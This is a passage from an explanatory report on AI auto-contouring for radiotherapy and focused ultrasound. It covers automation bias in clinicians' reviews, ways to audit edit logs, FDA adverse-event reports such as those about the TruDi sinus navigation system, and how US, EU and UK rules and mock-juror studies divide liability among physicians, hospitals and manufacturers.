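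Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias occurred but did little harm to the plans. On average, the highest dose to the rectum differed by less than 1 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) between the experts' outlines and the hospital's, both before and after the hospital began using the AI. A course of prostate treatment delivers about 60 Gy. The planners also outlined the femoral heads more consistently when they used the AI.

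### Why fewer edits can mean opposite things

A log records how far staff moved an edge, but not where the edge should have been. Suppose an AI outline is 4 mm off, and a careful reader moves it 3 mm in the right direction. A year later, the log shows readers moving the edge only 0.5 mm. The table gives three explanations for the smaller edits, with made-up numbers.

| Situation | AI error | Edit in the log | Error left |
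|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 mm | 3 mm | 1 mm |
| The model has improved | 1.5 mm | 0.5 mm | 1 mm |
| The reader has become careless | 4 mm | 0.5 mm | 3.5 mm |
| The reader now skips harmless errors | 4 mm | 0.5 mm | 3.5 mm, far from the beam |

The last three rows look identical in the log. Chupetlovska and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign of possible automation bias when an unchanged AI model's outlines increasingly match the approved ones and staff spend less time adjusting them. Improvement in the model can't explain this pattern, since the model is the same, but staff may be either checking carelessly or sensibly skipping edits that make no difference.

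Commissioning is also a doubtful baseline. Staff in Eindhoven edited slightly less in routine use than at commissioning, though the difference was not significant. Van Acht and colleagues doubt that automation bias was the cause, since staff at commissioning had to correct each outline to what they considered the truth and probably took extra care. The hospital later told staff not to spend long on structures that had no effect on treatment. The same might be true of the Cyprus audit.

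Telling the explanations apart takes a reference outline that the AI has not influenced. An audit could work like this:

1. Record which version of the software produced each outline.
2. Choose a random sample of recent patients, and have experts outline them without seeing the AI's version.
3. Compare the experts' outlines with both the AI's outline and the approved one, and do the same for a sample from the year before.
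4. Where the approved outline is wrong, recalculate the dose to see whether the error matters.

If the AI's outlines are now closer to the experts', the model has improved. If the AI's outlines have stayed the same but the approved outlines are now further from the experts', reviewers are correcting too little, and the dose calculation shows whether patients are worse off.

Two hospitals have done parts of this. The UCLA team compared approved outlines with those of blinded experts before and after the change. In Beijing, Wang and colleagues ran their first AI system on scans from before the hospital adopted it, and showed that the doctors' outlines of healthy organs had since shifted towards the software's. When the hospital later replaced the system, the match between the software's outlines and the doctors' rose again, from 0.88 to 0.95. This time much of the rise came from a better model,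 because two senior oncologists who did not know which system had drawn each unedited outline scored the new system's at 4.02 out of 5 and the old one's at 3.26.

An easier check is to have colleagues rate each other's work blind. In *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use* (2026), Simões, van der Velden and colleagues describe doing this at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They showed five radiographers three approved outlines of each organ from each colleague and asked whether each outline was acceptable. The person who edited the left parotid (a salivary gland) least had the lowest rating for that organ, an average of 2.2 acceptable outlines out of three. But the person who edited the mouth cavity most also averaged only 2.2 for that organ. Three outlines per person are very few, but the result suggests that hospitals should not reward staff simply for editing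 more. A hospital could also plant errors, as the OSAIRIS team did, and count how many its staff catch.

### Errors that an edit log misses

The Eindhoven system raises an alarm when an edit is unusually large or small for that organ. In six months it flagged 93 outlines, 88 that staff had edited more than usual and five that they had edited less. Twelve of the 93 turned out to be human errors.

Such a system is much better at finding AI errors that someone has corrected than errors that everyone has missed. Staff in Eindhoven left about nine in ten spinal canal outlines unedited, so a wrong outline that nobody edits does not stand out. The alarm did detect one real fault, when the AI began outlining the upper arm bone badly after a software update, but only because staff noticed and corrected the poor outlines. If they had accepted them, the log would have shown fewer edits, which would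 have looked like an improvement.

Commissioning tests are too small to fill this gap. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) recommends testing at least 20 local patients for each treatment protocol, and warns that such tests can easily miss rare errors. A test of 20 patients has an 82% chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 100. The college adds that some errors are hard to see because AI outlines tend to be smooth and plausible in shape.

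It makes sense to look for errors in scans of unusual patients. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, ran commercial outlining software on past scans from a Japanese hospital and deliberately included patients with pacemakers, artificial hips and collapsed lungs. Reviewers rejected none of the rectum outlines in men with ordinary anatomy, but about one in six in men with implants or a lot of gas in the rectum.

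The team also used the AI's unedited outlines to calculate doses for the treatments that 34 men had received. In seven men, the AI's outline of the rectum made an acceptable plan appear to break a dose limit. Checking those false alarms would take time. In one man, the plan did break a limit, but the AI's outline lowered the calculated dose by 4.25 Gy, so the plan appeared to pass. A planner who relied on the dose figures would have had no reason to recheck the outline.

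### The TruDi reports

Edit logs stop at the approved plan, so they don't show whether patients were later harmed. The main public source on such harm in the United States is MAUDE, the FDA's database of suspected problems with medical devices. The most prominent case involves TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters investigated it in an article that Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

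TruDi's seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the device, which had been on sale for about three years. Before the announcement, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has received at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

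Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The same surgeon performed both operations. One suit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order restricts access to the evidence behind that suit. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026.

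Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* names two AI features, TruSeg and TruPath. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks, which is a little like click mode. The surgeon then moves the instruments by hand, so a person is involved throughout.

Most of the injury reports instead allege that the system showed the instruments in the wrong place. Showing their position is a basic function of any navigation system, with or without AI, so an error there is not in itself evidence of an AI error. The AI might have made the problem worse, as one of the suits alleges.

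If the navigation display showed the wrong position, having a surgeon in charge may have been little protection. Surgeons working near the base of the skull use navigation because some of the anatomy is hidden, so they rely on the same display to notice a mistake. A physician who checks a focused ultrasound plan against the original scan has a better chance of noticing an error, because the scan does not depend on the AI's outline.

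### Why reports can't show cause or rate

Reports rose from eight to 100, or from about 2.7 to about 25 per year, a roughly ninefold increase. The rate per operation would not have changed if surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, but the FDA reports do not include the number of operations.

Sinus surgery also carries these risks without AI. *Complications Associated with Microdebriders in Otolaryngology Procedures from 2011 to 2021* found spinal fluid leaks and arterial injuries among the reports about microdebriders, which are ordinary powered cutting tools. To attribute such injuries to TruDi's AI, investigators would need to know how often they occur when similar surgeons treat similar patients without it.

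The database records suspected links between devices and harm. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers and hospitals must report an event if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury, or if a malfunction could do so in future. Doctors and patients can also report, but don't have to. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, and it sometimes receives several about one event. Publicity can prompt more reports. One of the TruDi strokes is the subject of both a lawsuit and an AI Incident Database entry, *Erin Ralph*, so anyone adding up cases from different sources could easily count it twice.

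The same caution applies to the totals for all medical AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 products that use AI. Only 115 of the reports (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern faults such as a broken cable or a flat battery, although some reporters may not have known that software was involved.

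Even a report that attributes an error to the algorithm can be wrong. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, and that some of the others came from problems with displaying the data. Medtronic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and readers can't check it from the reports alone.

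Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, since they normally follow an investigation. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, cited by Reuters, linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Reuters describes this as about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. It suggests that some AI devices reach the market before their makers have found the faults. However, a recall can concern a part unrelated to AI, and it does not necessarily mean that anyone was hurt.

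Reports can give a rough rate of problems when the number of procedures is known. For surgical robots, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites an analysis of 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, a period with an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations. From 2007 onwards, reports of injury or death averaged about 83 per 100,000 operations. The true rate is probably higher, because many events go unreported. About three-quarters of all the reports described malfunctions, not injuries.

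### Injuries from focused ultrasound

Yu and Luo (2011), in *Adverse Events of Extracorporeal Ultrasound-Guided High Intensity Focused Ultrasound Therapy*, reviewed side effects in 13,262 cases from two Chinese databases, covering seven types of ultrasound-guided machine. They counted treatments as well as injuries, which avoids the main weakness of the FDA reports, though clinics with poor results may have been less likely to publish. The review compares ultrasound guidance with MRI guidance, but it is too old to compare the autonomous, click and box modes of current AI software.

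FDA reports are also not designed to record whether a physician clicked on the target, edited the outline or simply approved it. The fields that *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists include the device, the manufacturer, the date and the type of event, followed by a written description, so the physician's part would appear only if someone thought to mention it. In radiotherapy, too, contouring errors and adverse events are still among the outcomes that need more evidence, according to *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2025) from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England.

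Focused ultrasound teams could collect this evidence fairly easily. The planning software would need to save the prompt, the AI's first mask, the approved mask and the position of every burst. After an injury, the team could then compare the burn with the two masks:

- **Inside both masks:** the AI included tissue that it should have left out, and the physician did not remove it.
- **Inside the approved mask only:** the physician added the tissue while editing.
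- **Outside both masks:** the outline was probably not to blame, and the team should look at the aim, the dose, movement or the spread of heat.

Comparing the safety of the modes would still take very many patients, because serious injuries are rare. If a bowel injury occurred in 1 in 1,000 treatments in click mode and 2 in 1,000 in autonomous mode, researchers would need about 23,500 treatments in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is equal to nearly a third of the number of patients who had focused ultrasound for any condition in 2024.

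Counting near misses would give an answer much sooner. If physicians had to remove bowel from 5% of the AI's masks in click mode and 10% in autonomous mode, about 430 treatments in each mode would be enough to detect the difference. The count would miss any bowel the physicians overlooked, so a second person would need to check a sample of the approved masks without knowing which mode had produced them.

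## Who is responsible in each mode

When an AI outline leads to a burn, the patient may blame the physician who approved the outline, the hospital that installed the software or the company that made it. American, European and British rules give duties to all three, but they rely heavily on the physician. None of the rules described below sets a different standard for autonomous, click or box mode. The mode still matters in a dispute because it affects who chose the target and what evidence remains.

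### Why US clearance relies on the physician

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Lee and colleagues report that the agency puts all surgical robots in Class II, for moderate risk, partly because of a precedent it set in 1993, when it put the first surgical robot, a camera holder called AESOP, in that class. The manufacturer of a Class II device can usually get 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

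The surgeon's review of automated actions is also part of the safety case. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon controls the instruments directly and continuously. Lee and colleagues point out that this definition makes the surgeon entirely responsible for safety. But it no longer fits the seven robots they rated at level 2 or 3.

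The FDA's 2026 order *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* puts one type of imaging AI in Class II as well, with extra requirements called special controls. This software comes with a change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make updates that the FDA agreed to in advance. After an injury, investigators would therefore need to know which version drew the outline.

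The ExAblate received premarket approval for treating fibroids in 2004 through the stricter process for high-risk devices, while the AI outlining tool for TULSA has a 510(k) clearance, the route for moderate-risk devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. A 510(k) clearance generally does not block such claims, so a patient may find it easier to sue the maker of a cleared outlining tool than the maker of an approved machine. If the claim against the manufacturer fails, the physician and the hospital are the main parties left to sue.

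The FDA does not accept that a physician's review can replace its own. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) describes a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice software changes that affected safety. The FDA refused in April 2026, partly because an error may go unnoticed until after a patient has been misdiagnosed. The petition concerned software that detects, diagnoses or analyses disease, but a physician approving an outline has the same difficulty noticing errors wherever the true edge is invisible.

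### Testing the physician and the software together

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers seeking permission to sell an AI device describe in their submission how much the device automates compared with current practice, who will interpret its output and how that output fits into the clinical work.

The FDA also distinguishes tests of whether the software's output is correct from tests of the "human-device team", which measure whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as without it or with another device. Some products need both. For an outlining tool, the first test would score the AI's mask and the second would score the outline that physicians approve after seeing the mask.

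In the experiment by Arjmandi and colleagues, the oncologists would have failed the second test on the prostate because they did better there by hand. Testing the software alone could not have shown this.

The draft also covers human factors validation, in which manufacturers look for user errors that could cause serious harm. For box mode, manufacturers should watch clinicians draw their own boxes, since testing with computed boxes cannot show what happens when a hurried physician includes the bowel in the box.

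The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. AI and surgical robots are both on the FDA's guidance list for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's main idea, which is to rate a device separately on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Separate ratings suit outlining because moving from click mode to autonomous mode makes the software more independent but doesn't change how serious a burned bowel is. The proposal would probably cover a planner like FUAS-Agents, which uses a language model to write the treatment plan, but it might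 not cover an ordinary segmentation network.

### A European duty that starts in 2028

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

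Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since wrong AI advice has misled even physicians who had taken a course in using AI. A manufacturer could satisfy the wording about automation bias with an on-screen warning, but this does little if the physician cannot see the true edge.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The law firm CMS includes medical devices in this group. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

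Many machines will be exempt from the duties for longer. A manufacturer that has put at least one unit of a model on the EU market before the deadline can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new machine in 2029 whose outlining software never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

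The rules could change again before they take effect. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make medical device law the main framework for AI in these products.

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) deals separately with compensation. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The patient must still show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can presume these points in some technically complex cases.

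### What British guidance asks of the approver

Under the UK Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 guidance, the professional who approves an AI contour for radiotherapy is "ultimately responsible" for its use. The journal version, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026), uses the phrase "overall responsibility". The approving professional is usually a cancer doctor, but a hospital can delegate approval to a radiographer or a dosimetrist.

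The guidance refers to the UK's 2017 regulations on medical radiation for the division of roles. Those regulations do not cover ultrasound because it is not ionising radiation, so the guidance is a useful model of good practice for focused ultrasound rather than a rule.

The college advises reviewers to check the structures one at a time, starting with the target and the organs closest to it, and to look at every slice from three directions. Display settings matter because bowel gas can look like fat on the wrong setting. The college lists missing bowel gas, or missing bowel wall beside the gas, among the common errors of AI outlines. A checklist can reduce automation bias and document that a person reviewed the outline.

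If a physician checks five structures on 25 slices from each of three directions, at two seconds per slice, the review takes 12.5 minutes. Drawing the target by hand takes about 18 minutes, so a thorough review could use up much of the time the AI saves. The college therefore wants hospitals to give reviewers dedicated time. It also expects hospitals to retest the software at least once a year and train staff in its typical errors. A physician with two minutes for the review can't do what the guidance describes, and the hospital should then share the blame for a missed error.

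The table shows which of these duties were in force in early December 2026.

| Source | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance or approval | Manufacturer must show that the device meets the standard for its route to market | Binding |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Manufacturer should test the physician and the device together where appropriate | Not binding |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Manufacturer and hospital must support their staff's understanding of AI | Binding |
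| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Manufacturer must make oversight possible; hospital must assign competent people | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 |
| Royal College of Radiologists | Approver takes responsibility; hospital provides testing, training and time | Professional guidance |

### One bowel burn in four modes

Suppose a woman has focused ultrasound for a fibroid, and a loop of bowel lies against her womb. The approved mask includes part of the bowel. Nobody has marked the bowel as an organ to spare, so the planning software gives no warning. The beam burns the bowel, which later perforates.

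Under American and British negligence law, a wrong outline does not by itself make the physician liable. The patient has to show that the physician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. It is much less clear what that standard requires of a physician reviewing an AI outline. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, note that "clinically acceptable" has no standard definition for an automatic contour. Experts would agree that an outline containing bowel is unacceptable, but they might disagree about one whose edge is off by 3 mm.

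| Mode | Who chose the target | Who could have seen the error | What the record could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Software; the physician accepted its choice | Physician at approval | The AI's mask and the time of approval |
| Click | Physician chose the object; software drew its edge | Physician when clicking and at approval | Where the physician clicked |
| Box | Physician chose the region; software chose the tissue inside it | Physician when drawing the box and at approval | Whether the box included the bowel |
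| Editing | Software or physician first; physician settled the final outline | Physician while editing and at approval | Who added the bowel, or who left it in |

In all four modes, the operator might also have noticed the bowel on an image during treatment, and the manufacturer or the hospital might have found the fault in earlier tests. The last column assumes that the software saves this information.

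In autonomous mode, the patient has the strongest argument against the manufacturer, because the software made every choice that put the bowel in the mask. The manufacturer would reply that its instructions require a physician to check. A log of the slices the physician viewed would be more useful than the time of approval, which proves only that someone pressed a button. Approval of 25 slices after four seconds would support the patient's case, while several minutes spent on the slices beside the bowel would suggest that the error was hard to see.

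In click mode, the position of the click distinguishes the physician's mistakes from the software's. If the physician clicked the centre of the fibroid and the mask spread into the bowel, the physician chose the right target and the software drew the wrong edge. If the click landed on the bowel, the physician made the first mistake. The click marks the target but not its edge, so it would be unfair to treat a correct click as approval of the resulting mask.

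Responsibility is more open to dispute in box mode. A rectangle around an irregular fibroid nearly always includes other tissue, and the software is meant to separate that tissue from the target. A manufacturer might still blame the physician for drawing a box that included the bowel, but users do draw loose boxes, so the manufacturer should expect this and test for it. The physician's position is weaker if the software warned that the box was too large.

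Editing produces the best record but may also expose the physician to the most blame. If the AI's mask left the bowel out and the physician's brush added it, the physician caused the error. If the AI's mask included the bowel, the log may show that the physician moved the edge in the right direction but not far enough, as the physicians in Essen often did. A lawyer could argue that this partial correction proves the physician saw the problem and failed to fix it, but the physician may equally have been making an honest attempt to find an edge that was hard to see.

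Corrections make responsibility even harder to assign, because a physician's click to fix the left edge of the mask can make the software extend the right edge into the bowel. The software drew the new error, but in response to the click. To work out how the error arose, investigators would need a record of the mask after every click.

The Royal College of Radiologists warns that moving images between systems can strip out the details of which software version drew the contour, and advises hospitals to archive the AI's original files. Without those files, a court might not be able to tell an autonomous contour from a carefully edited one.

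### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a physician was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants read different versions of the case, which varied in whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, whether the AI had found the abnormality.

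Mock jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. In that case, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, which sells radiology AI. Bernstein says that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Penn State reports that the jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

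AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged less harshly when told how often the AI made errors. This makes sense because dismissing a warning is more reasonable if the software often raises false alarms. If manufacturers published error rates, physicians could more easily defend a decision to overrule the AI.

In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a similar case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% after two reviews. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger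 than 22 points.

A second review may reduce blame more than error. In the Milan mammography experiment, judging the scan before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect radiologists from error. A hospital that adds a second review mainly to impress a jury could spend time on a step that barely helps patients.

These experiments were about missed diagnoses, not burns, and participants read short summaries instead of hearing expert witnesses and deliberating. If real jurors judge outlines in the same way, physicians have a legal reason not to change the AI's outline. Jurors would see a physician's decision to overrule the AI only when it went wrong, because a correct decision prevents the injury that would lead to a trial.

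### Can one clinician be the final safeguard?

Supporters of a named human decision-maker argue that someone must have the authority and the duty to stop a bad treatment. The physician knows the patient, can look at the original scan and can refuse to treat. The Royal College of Radiologists calls clinician review the only method that will catch one-off failures. It also lists emphasizing human accountability as one way to reduce automation bias. Naming a person also helps the patient after an injury, because the manufacturer and the hospital might otherwise blame each other.

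Critics reply that making physicians responsible doesn't help them see errors. Physicians leave part of the error in place even when they know their job is to correct the outline. They also cannot inspect the training data or learn from one patient how often the software fails. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. These groups are right that the manufacturer has far more information about the software's failures, though they also have an interest in moving liability away from their members.

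Each side is right about some errors. A physician who looks at the whole mask should notice if it surrounds the wrong side of the womb or includes an obvious loop of bowel, so it is fair to blame one who approves such a mask without looking. It is much less fair to blame a physician for an edge that is a few millimetres off in tissue where experts disagree. The manufacturer can measure that kind of error over hundreds of patients and build in a margin for it.

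The manufacturer may also be liable even when a physician is named as responsible. Courts can divide fault among several parties, and professional guidance that calls the approver "ultimately responsible" does not decide a patient's claim against a company. The lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system could clarify how courts divide fault when a surgeon relies on AI.

A manufacturer that counts on the physician's review to make its software safe should have to prove that the review works. It could plant errors in outlines, give physicians a realistic amount of time to review them, and publish the share they catch. If physicians missed more than a quarter of the planted errors in bowel outlines, as clinicians did with errors in head and neck scans in the OSAIRIS test, the manufacturer would know before the first sale that some errors would get through. It would then be hard to argue that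 the physician alone was to blame for a resulting burn.
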